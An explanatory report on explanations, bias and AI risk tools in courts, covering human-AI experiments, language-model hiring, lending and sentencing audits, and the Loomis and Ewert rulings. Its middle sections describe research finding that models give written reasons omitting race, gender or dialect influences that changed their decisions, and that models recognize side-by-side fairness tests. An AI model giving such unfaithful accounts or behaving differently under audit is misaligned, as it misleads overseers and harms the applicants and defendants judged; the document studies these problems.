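Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured people's decisions as well as their opinions. They recruited 350 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and asked them to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. An AI system gave a prediction for each applicant. It predicted repayment for three in five men and two in five women, so the rate for women was 0.67 of the rate for men.

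The applications were real, but the researchers added a gender to each one and made men more likely to have repaid. Some participants worked with a model that used gender directly, and they saw each applicant's gender. The others worked with a model that used the applicant's university, and they saw the university instead of the gender. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so university was a proxy for gender. In both groups, some participants also saw a chart of how much each input pushed the prediction up or down.

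The table gives the estimated effect of adding the chart. An asterisk marks effects that were statistically significant.

| | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| People who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Women predicted to repay | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Men predicted to repay | −4 points | 0 |
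| Women's rate divided by men's | −0.13* | −0.10* |

People noticed the bias when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed university. In both cases, the chart led them to reject more women, and their decisions became less equal. Some participants adopted the model's bias as their own reasoning, writing that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college.

The charts also made participants more accurate, by 4 points for the model that used gender and 2 points for the one that used university. But the researchers had built the data with women repaying less often, so following the model's bias counted as accuracy. The same could happen with a risk tool if arrests overstate one group's offending.

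After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the AI had failed the "80 percent rule", a US guideline that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. Some of the participants who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

Among people who had the charts and saw universities, learning about the bias raised the ratio of women's rate to men's by 0.10. Learning about the women's colleges as well raised it by 0.16 and lowered people's rating of the AI's fairness by 0.66. Among people without the charts, learning both facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.42 but did not significantly change their decisions. They knew that the system was biased but could not see how much the university had counted in a particular case.

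This is weaker evidence for combining explanations with disclosure than it looks. Goyal and colleagues also found that the ratio was only 0.03 higher among people who had the chart and both disclosures than among people who had none of them, a difference that could easily be chance. The disclosures had mostly undone the harm that the charts caused. Some people never changed their minds, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

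The researchers cite a 2023 experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin that had a similar result. Explanations led participants to make less fair decisions, and the effect continued after they lost access to the AI.

These results suggest that a court should not expect a judge to correct for proxies using only a list of a risk tool's inputs. The judge would at least need to know which inputs are linked to race and how the tool's ratings differ by race. In this experiment, even that information produced no clear gain over giving people no explanation.

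### Fairer decisions that are no more accurate

In the loan experiment, the explanations truthfully described the model's inputs and still made decisions less equal. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022; final version 2024) helps to explain how that can happen. Its 600 participants, recruited through Prolific, each read 14 short online biographies and decided whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. They earned a bonus for correct answers.

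An AI recommended an answer for each biography, and its mistakes followed stereotypes about men and women.

| | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Women who were professors | 1 | 3 |
| Men who were professors | 3 | 0 |
| Women who were teachers | 3 | 0 |
| Men who were teachers | 1 | 3 |

One group saw no explanation. A second saw LIME highlights from a model that relied on words related to gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". A third saw highlights from a model that relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so every group received the same 14 recommendations, six of which were wrong.

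People rated the AI as less fair when the highlights showed gendered words, and they overrode it more often. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article, that override rates in the two groups with highlights differed by 4.5 percentage points, or about one extra override in every 22 biographies. But people were no better at choosing which recommendations to override, and neither kind of highlight significantly changed their overall accuracy.

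The gendered highlights still reduced the gaps in error rates between men and women. To see how this is possible, suppose a participant follows every recommendation and misclassifies 75 percent of the women professors and none of the men professors, a gap of 75 points. The gap for teachers is also 75 points, but there the errors are on men. If she then suspects bias and changes two women from "teacher" to "professor", one correctly and one wrongly, she misclassifies half of the women professors and a third of the women teachers. The gaps fall to 50 and 42 points, but she still gets 8 of the 14 people right.

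Highlights of job-related words had the opposite effect. People accepted more of the recommendations that fit stereotypes, including wrong ones, and the gaps grew. These explanations were faithful, because LIME was describing a simple model that did use those words. The participants were wrong only in what they inferred from them, since a model that relies on sensible-looking words can still make more mistakes about women professors than about men.

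Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that a person's sense of fairness is a poor substitute for measuring whether decisions are fair. In their experiment, low fairness ratings were associated with more overrides, but not with better ones. Shifting errors between groups may sometimes be worthwhile, but a court should know when this has happened. In a bail case, such a shift could mean releasing one more person who will not reoffend and one more who will.

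*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a similar pattern in other research on AI advice. Explanations can make people more confident in their decisions and make the AI seem more useful, but they rarely help people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

### Showing people a chart of the bias

People might do better with an explanation designed to reveal bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 48 Prolific participants, none of them expert decision-makers. The participants decided whether to grant parole using profiles from the COMPAS data, which the researchers rebalanced so that criminal records and reoffending were unrelated to race and sex.

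Every participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each input contributed to it. The recommendations were right half the time. The researchers generated the charts' figures at random, so they did not describe the bias of any real model.

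Daish and colleagues then measured the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates. The gap shrank with each addition, which they interpret as evidence that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants also made more decisions each time, and a gap calculated from a few decisions tends to be large even if the person has no bias. The last row below shows the gap expected from a participant who is right 60 percent of the time for both races.

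| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Chance alone would produce almost the whole decline. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found that the unequal numbers of decisions made no significant difference, but this is hard to reconcile with the last row. Their results therefore do not show that the charts made decisions fairer. A better test would give each participant the same number of decisions every time and use a model that actually has the bias shown in the chart.

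### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, February 2026) examined whether a persuasive explanation can keep people's trust when the AI is wrong. The study showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, on subjects from medicine to law, with an answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based that trust on.

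Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65 percent of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, their average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The near-tie probably exaggerates how easily the explanations fooled people. People who recognized a wrong answer would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge, which would remove them from the comparison. The researchers had also filtered out the least convincing explanations beforehand. Difficulty clearly mattered, though. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, while on hard questions people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones.

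None of the questions concerned fairness, and participants rated their trust instead of making a decision that affected anyone. The study is still relevant to risk scores because judges usually can't check a score independently. A judge who reads that a defendant scored 7 because of prior arrests and youth can check the arrests and the age, but not whether 7 is the right score or whether the formula also used race.

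### Students and online workers in place of judges

None of these experiments tested judges. The law students in the bail study come closest, since all of them knew something about bail. But they were asked whether to deploy a model, which is more like a county deciding whether to buy a tool than a judge deciding about one defendant. The students had only a single page of rules to go on, while a county could ask the vendor for the full formula or for results by race, and could refuse to buy the tool without them.

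Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their online workers were not the people who would use such a tool. Goyal and colleagues chose loans partly because ordinary people make lending decisions on the website that supplied their data. They warn that the results may not carry over to work that requires more expertise or has higher stakes. A judge who has worked in the same city for years may also recognize a neighborhood as a proxy for race more easily than Goyal and colleagues' participants recognized a women's college as a proxy for gender.

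In the study by Fan and colleagues, education and subject made some difference to how well participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants with doctorates rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.31 and in right answers at 4.87 on a seven-point scale, while people with less formal education showed a smaller difference. On questions about social science and law, the average ratings were 3.92 for wrong answers and 5.04 for right ones. People with relevant training may therefore be harder to mislead, although even participants with doctorates trusted wrong answers only about half a point less than right ones.

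Judges also work under conditions that none of the experiments reproduced. They hear from lawyers who may challenge a score, and they may have to justify a decision in public. They may have only a few minutes for each case and see the same tool's scores every day for years. These conditions could make explanations more or less misleading than they were in the experiments, so the percentages cannot reliably predict how often judges in California or elsewhere would misread an explanation.

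Experienced people can make the same basic error, however. In the bail study, people with legal training read a summary that didn't mention race and concluded that they could trust a model that used it. Expertise in bail would not have revealed the rules missing from the summary. They needed to see those rules, or to test how the model's output changed when a defendant's race changed.

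## The reasons language models give for their decisions

The law students in the bail study read summaries that researchers had written about a model. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write its own account of its decisions. Given a person's record and a question, it can produce an answer and a paragraph of reasons. Researchers call the reasons a chain of thought when they come before the answer.

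LIME and SHAP produce numbers that an analyst can compare with the model's output. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Nothing in this process guarantees that the stated reasons are what changed the answer. The reasons also contain no formula, so an analyst can't measure their fidelity to the model. For example, "his limited record suggests low risk" doesn't imply any particular answer for the next defendant.

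The reasons a language model gives may affect its decision. If the model writes its reasons first, it then predicts its answer from all the text so far, including those reasons. But the defendant's name is also in that text, and it can influence both the answer and which facts the model stresses in its reasoning.

Turpin and others reported an early example in 2023. On questions that invited a stereotype, models justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

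### Changing only a name

The standard test gives a model the same record twice, changing only a name or another sign of group membership, and compares the model's decisions with the reasons it gives. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines the test precisely. Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés, each under a Black-associated name and a white-associated name. It accepts 50 only under the Black-associated name and 10 only under the white-associated name. The gap in acceptance rates is 40 in 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

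A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some of these 60 changes may have nothing to do with race. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often, and a split as uneven as 50 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in a million. The researcher then reads the reasons the model gave in the 60 cases where the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues treat an influence as unmentioned if the model cites it in no more than 30 percent of such cases. They count a statement that race is "not a factor" as a mention.

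The test can show that names affect decisions overall, but it usually can't show that a name decided one person's case, because a change in any single decision might be due to chance.

### The same résumé under two names

Karvonen and Marks applied this test to hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from information technology workers and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

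With short, simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the prompt included Meta's description, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) recommended Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11.

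Across the study, the gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Asking the commercial models to write their reasoning first removed the measurable gap, but it came back when the prompt also limited acceptance to candidates in the top 10 percent. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender in any setting where the models had shown a significant gap. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which had been trained to reason at length before answering. In one setting it recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often, and for 63 résumés, changing the name or pronoun changed its decision. It did not acknowledge either characteristic in its reasoning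 on any of those résumés. If it had disclosed the influence even 5 percent of the time, at least one of the 63 cases would very probably have included a disclosure.

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed the same résumé, from someone with about 20 years of military IT experience, under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both answers praised the candidate's experience and leadership and raised concerns about the military background and the résumé's format. For Williams, the model wrote that "the core IT skills are transferable" and recommended an interview. For Baker, it gave the same concerns more weight and recommended rejection. Someone who read only one answer would find nothing wrong with it, since the facts it cites are on the résumé.

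### Changing what the model represents internally

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence of race and gender from inside language models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers ran scenarios about people of different races through each model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives the direction in which the activations shift when the person's apparent race changes. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

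While the model reads a résumé, the method moves the activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the résumé's position along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose the average position is 4 for white candidates and −2 for Black candidates, so the midpoint is 1. Résumés at 3.8 and −1.5 both move to 1. Their activations do not change in any direction at right angles to this one.

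The researchers edited four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and change. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. They had taken the directions from short invented scenarios, but the method also worked on real résumés.

Editing the race direction also worked when race was only implied. In one experiment, the researchers removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni network. The models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. A preference for particular colleges could have other causes, but this edit greatly reduced it, which suggests that the models were using the college as a proxy for race.

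The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic hiring setting, it raised one model's overall acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67 percent. Closing an 11-point gap by raising the less favored group would add only 5.5 points to the average, so the edit must have done more than equalize the groups. A court that edited a bail model this way would need to check how many people the model recommended detaining as well as the gap between groups.

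The researchers had not searched the reasoning of any of the edited models. Arcuschin and colleagues partly fill this gap by testing two of them, both from Google's Gemma 3 family. They found that each model's hiring decisions were influenced by a factor that seldom appeared in its reasoning. One model favored African American names by 3.3 points, and the other favored women by 5.

### Influences that nobody thought to test

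A researcher who tests only race and gender will miss other influences on a model's decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 applications and suggest features that might affect a decision. Other models then wrote two versions of each application, one with the suggested feature and one without. The researchers tested seven models this way on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions.

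The influences found to be missing from the models' explanations changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the effects of gender favored women, and all the effects of race and ethnicity favored minorities. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an obstacle in one answer and as acceptable in another.

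Some influences were less obvious. Three models favored loan applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favored applications with a formal tone. A lender might defend these preferences, but proficiency in English can be a proxy for national origin. An applicant who read only the model's reasons would have no cause to raise the issue.

To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favor certain features and to conceal that it was doing so. They detected 85 percent of these planted biases, so the method probably misses some real ones too.

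### When the reasoning does mention race

Written reasoning sometimes shows that a model is paying attention to race, but how often this happens differs greatly between models. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6 percent of its responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the same feature in 67.5 percent. One Grok response described an applicant named Shanice as "likely underrepresented minority based on name". Some of Grok's responses gave diversity as a reason to admit a student, which is the kind of disclosure an auditor would hope for.

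In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Checking the claim that race had no effect still requires changing the name and comparing the decisions. In hiring, Grok favored Black-associated names by about 3 points, usually without mentioning them, so even the model that disclosed the most left out some of what affected its decisions.

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) gives an example, based on COMPAS records, in which two chains of thought both reach a high-risk rating for a defendant, but only one uses his race as a central reason. The paper uses a second model to score reasoning for fairness, and this model usually gives higher scores to chains that rely only on the evidence provided. An agency could catch some open discrimination this way. But if it discarded every chain that mentioned race, this defendant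 would still get a high-risk rating, and the reasons given for it would look neutral.

### Dialect

Dialect can signal race, as names can. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared texts in African American English with texts in standard American English, including about 2,000 matched pairs with the same meaning. In one pair, the texts begin "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

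In one experiment, language models decided hypothetical trials in which the defendant's text was the only evidence. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7 percent when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

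The study based court decisions on a single tweet, which no real court would do, and its models ranged from the very early GPT-2 to GPT-4. It is still relevant to written reasons because it also included direct questions about African Americans. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered these with only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant", but associated speakers of African American English with only negative ones, such as "lazy". Training on human feedback had made the direct descriptions more favorable without clearly changing the associations with dialect. A model's description of a group is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat members of that group.

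Later models still penalize African American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All 19 rated Black-associated names as more hireable than white-associated names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But they also all rated people who introduced themselves in African American English as less hireable than people who gave the same information in standard English, by an average of 30.5 points. An auditor who changed only the names would conclude that the models favored Black applicants.

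Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that is easiest to notice. He adds that models rarely acknowledge these effects when asked to justify their ratings. The dialect result rests on only 15 pairs of introductions. An employer might argue that formal English matters for some jobs, but it would be much harder to argue that a defendant's grammar is evidence of guilt.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate matched tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The differences between dialects were larger when a model rated both tweets together than when it rated them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect rose by about half. The researchers also retrained a small Llama model to give both versions the same scores, but this reduced the difference for only about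 half of the traits.

### Newer models and tests they recognize

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points.

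Vohra and Ravikiran's results are good evidence that these models treat names almost equally in simple prompts. But Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias in simple prompts. Bias appeared only when they added a company's description or a demand for top candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal and mostly turned off the models' reasoning, so their results don't show how the newer models would behave in a more realistic setting or what reasons they would give.

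They also found a problem with showing a model several versions of the same application side by side. The models always ranked the versions as equal, whether they differed in race or only in a hobby. When asked later what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. A tie in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants. The researchers avoided this problem by varying the quality of the applications as well as the names and balancing the combinations across many requests. The models then identified the purpose only 2 percent of the time.

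The result of a test can also depend on which signal of group membership it uses. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed the responses in ways that only partly overlapped. A model that passes a test using names could fail one using dialect, and a court file may contain both.

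### Sentencing and reoffending

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models on short cases closer to the work of a criminal court. They asked the models to recommend, for instance, diversion, probation or incarceration for a first-time offender caught with marijuana. Replacing "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington", or a similar change, altered 3.7 percent of the recommendations in criminal cases. Changes in punctuation or a single synonym altered about 5 percent of decisions across the whole benchmark, so the names had no clear effect. But they gave each model only about ten of the criminal cases, too few to rule out an effect in any one model.

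The researchers then built 300 pairs of cases from the Broward County data, using real charges, ages and prior offenses, and tested GPT-5.2 on them.

| What changed | Pairs | Decisions that changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or race | 200 | 7.5% | 4.6–12.0% |
| Source of the risk assessment | 50 | 14% | 7.0–26.2% |
| Wording about reoffending or rehabilitation | 50 | 16% | 8.3–28.5% |

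The decisions differed in 15 of the 200 pairs that tested names, and random variation of 5 percent would produce about 10, so the result could be chance. The count also includes differences in either direction, so harsher decisions for white defendants could be as common as harsher decisions for Black defendants. There is stronger evidence that the model responded to the source of the risk assessment and to the wording, although both tests were small.

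Basu and Chakraborty also compared the reasons given for 140 decisions that had changed, across all their subjects. They call a change "reasoned" if the reasons changed too, which happened in 80 percent of cases. The term is too generous where only a name had changed, because a name isn't relevant to the decision. The changed decision in Karvonen and Marks's example of Williams and Baker would count as reasoned by this definition.

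Under the proposed remedy, the language model only fills in a form with facts such as the charge and the prior record, and a fixed rule makes the decision. This reduced the share of changed decisions for seven of nine models, in one case from 5.5 percent to zero, but for GPT-5.2 the share rose from 3.7 to 6.2 percent. The rule can be read in full, like the points table of the PSA. The model can still fill in the form differently for different people, so someone would have to test that step.

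Other studies have found that models respond to details of legal cases that should be irrelevant. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), changing the defense lawyer's gender from male to non-binary lowered the sentences predicted by one model, Qwen2.5 72B, by an estimated 1.8 months. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors and were generally harsher toward defendants whose background was opposite to the juror's. The prompts told the models what kind of juror to imitate, so Wu's result is evidence about simulated juries, not about how a model would judge a defendant by default.

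Human judges are also an imperfect standard. *Judge AI* (2026) gave language models a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with human judges. The judges had tended to rule for sympathetic defendants although sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it did not affect the models' decisions.

### The trials in Los Angeles and Riverside

Two California courts are testing Learned Hand, a language-model tool made by a company of the same name. Los Angeles County Superior Court began its pilot in February 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *Los Angeles County Superior Court to pilot AI tool* (2026), a select group of judges can use it for case summaries, research, analysis and help with drafting. Court leaders said it would not replace judges' decisions.

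CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reported in May that judges were using the tool mainly in civil cases, but that documents pointed to possible use in criminal cases. It also found that the court's civil and probate attorneys in Riverside County were mainly using the tool to draft research memos for judges. None of these reports describe the tool as scoring defendants or predicting whether they will reoffend. It does a different job from COMPAS, which California's prison system uses.

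Research on written reasons is relevant because a memo can influence a judge without containing a score. Learned Hand links its output to the documents in the case file, which lets a judge check that a stated fact is there. The judge could not tell from the links whether the tool had stressed different facts because of a party's name or dialect. In the example of Williams and Baker, almost every fact would have passed such a check.

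Learned Hand combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters reported that, as of May, the company said it tested for bias and accuracy but had not published results. The state's annual report on high-risk automated systems would not provide these results either, because the law that requires the report exempts the judicial branch, as Johnson notes in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. A useful published test would run the same case files through the tool with different names and dialects, then compare which facts the memos included and what they recommended.

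## What courts have accepted as evidence about a risk score

A defendant who thinks a risk score is unfair usually has to persuade a judge without seeing the formula or anyone else's scores. The highest courts of Wisconsin, Canada and the European Union have each ruled on what such a person can demand. Wisconsin's court allowed a judge to consider a score from a secret formula, partly because the defendant could check the facts used to calculate it. The EU court gave people a right to an explanation they can understand. Only the Canadian court asked for research that could show whether a tool works worse for one group than for another.

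### How COMPAS entered Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them.

Loomis's presentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record on supervision and the risk tools. The judge sentenced him to six years in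 confinement and five on supervision, out of a maximum of seventeen and a half years in total.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. An expert for the defense testified that the judge did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even which state those people came from. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

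### Why checking the facts was enough

Loomis mainly argued that he could not verify a score whose formula Northpointe kept secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a death penalty case. The main opinion there found a violation of due process because the judge had relied partly on information that the defendant had no chance to deny or explain.

The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis's position was different because he and the judge had the same COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions with their answers, including how many times police had arrested him (12) and how many times he had faced a new charge or arrest while on probation (4). Loomis could check these answers against public records and argue that other facts made the score wrong.

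Letting defendants check the answers behind their scores helps them find mistakes in their records, like the one in Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS assessment. But a list of correct answers contains even less information about the formula than a LIME or SHAP report, which at least gives each input a number. If a tool added 1 point per arrest for white defendants and 2 for Black defendants, a Black defendant with 12 arrests would get 24 points instead of 12. His report would correctly list 12 arrests, and he could confirm that figure without learning anything about the rule.

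The justices knew little more about the formula than Loomis did. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it without explanation, even though, Abrahamson wrote, it "needed all the help it could get."

The research on accuracy was mixed. A 2012 study in New York found that the recidivism scale predicted satisfactorily. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found that the general scale met the usual standard of accuracy and the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed a validation study of its own. The court also cited ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates, published seven weeks before the ruling. The court said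 it could not judge the reliability of any of this research, and it responded to the doubts by requiring written warnings.

### Group data and gender

Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, whereas COMPAS predicts from the behavior of groups. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that, as a result, someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offense.

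The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem, but thought that a score considered alongside other evidence gave the judge more complete information. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion. Discretion is useful when a judge knows something about the person that the score doesn't reflect, but much less useful against racial bias in the tool, because the judge would need to know which scores the bias had raised and by how much.

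The third claim concerned gender. Because the formula was secret, the parties disagreed about how COMPAS took gender into account. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same gender. Adding points for being male would raise his score, whereas ranking him only against men would give him a lower score than ranking him against everyone, if men tend to have higher raw scores than women.

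The court ruled against Loomis without settling which account was right. It reasoned that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, so considering gender made the scores more accurate and served defendants as well as the state. It added that Loomis had not proved by clear and convincing evidence that the sentencing judge had relied on gender.

The court also noted that the defendant had brought no equal protection claim. Such a claim might have made the argument from accuracy harder to defend. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but men only at 21, although the state had offered statistics to justify the difference. The Wisconsin ruling therefore allows a judge to consider a score that directly uses a protected attribute, but it leaves open whether that use would survive an equal protection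 challenge.

### What the written cautions can show

The court ruled that judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

Judges may consult COMPAS when diverting low-risk people from prison, which is hard to reconcile with these limits. If two people are both headed to prison and a judge diverts only the one with the low score, the other goes to prison partly because his score was higher. If COMPAS wrongly gives high scores to members of one racial group more often than to others, that group will lose more of these chances to avoid prison.

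Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
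- The developers intended COMPAS for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

Suppose a Black defendant in Wisconsin has a score of 8 and believes the tool discriminates against him. He learns from the first warning that he cannot check whether it uses race directly, and none of the warnings lists an input he could investigate as a proxy for race. The third warning mentions a possible disparity in outcomes but includes no figures.

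A judge who took that warning seriously still would not know whether to discount the score of 8. The gap in false positive rates in Broward County might suggest discounting it, but higher-risk scores there were right at least as often for Black defendants as for white defendants, which suggests no discount. Every report carries the same warnings, whatever the defendant's race or score, so they cannot show that this particular score is wrong. At most, the defendant's lawyer can use them to argue that the judge should give COMPAS less weight.

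Loomis might not have won a new hearing even if he had proved bias. His judge had not seen the full set of warnings at sentencing, but the justices were satisfied because he said the scores had made no difference. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. An appeals court has to decide whether a judge considered a score or relied on it largely from the judge's own account, and the judge may not know how much the score influenced him.

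The ruling is easier to defend as an answer to the claims Loomis made. Judges predicted reoffending long before COMPAS existed, often by intuition, and defendants cannot inspect a judge's intuition any more than they can inspect COMPAS's formula. The court had earlier warned judges against conclusions that merely seem right at the moment. The opinion records no mistake in the 21 answers, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. A ban would also have removed evidence that can keep low-risk people out of prison. The justices expected courts to update the ruling's warnings as research improved.

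These are good reasons to reject a due process claim, but they don't support a county that cites *Loomis* as evidence that COMPAS treats racial groups equally, because nobody asked the court to decide that. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, so a judge would at least have had to say what he thought of the studies on race.

### The Canadian demand for research

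Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, began complaining in 2000 about the tools that Canada's prison service used to assess him. At trial, he challenged five of them, which measured psychopathy or predicted violent or sexual reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service used the results of some of them in decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole.

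Ewert relied on a law that requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that a score is itself information about a prisoner, so the service had to take reasonable steps to ensure that the score was accurate. The government had argued that the law required only accurate record-keeping. Two of the nine judges agreed, reading the law as covering facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record, and the correct recording of his test scores. On that reading, Ewert would have had roughly the protection that Loomis had.

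The outcome then depended on who had to produce the evidence. An expert whom the trial judge trusted had testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. The Supreme Court said that Ewert did not have to show this, but he did have to show that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, which in practice might mean showing that it had some reason to doubt the tools.

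Ample evidence supported this. The service had known about the concerns since 2000. It had studied other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no such research on these five. In 2005 it closed Ewert's grievance by telling him that a review was under way, and ten years later the trial judge found no evidence that anyone had finished it.

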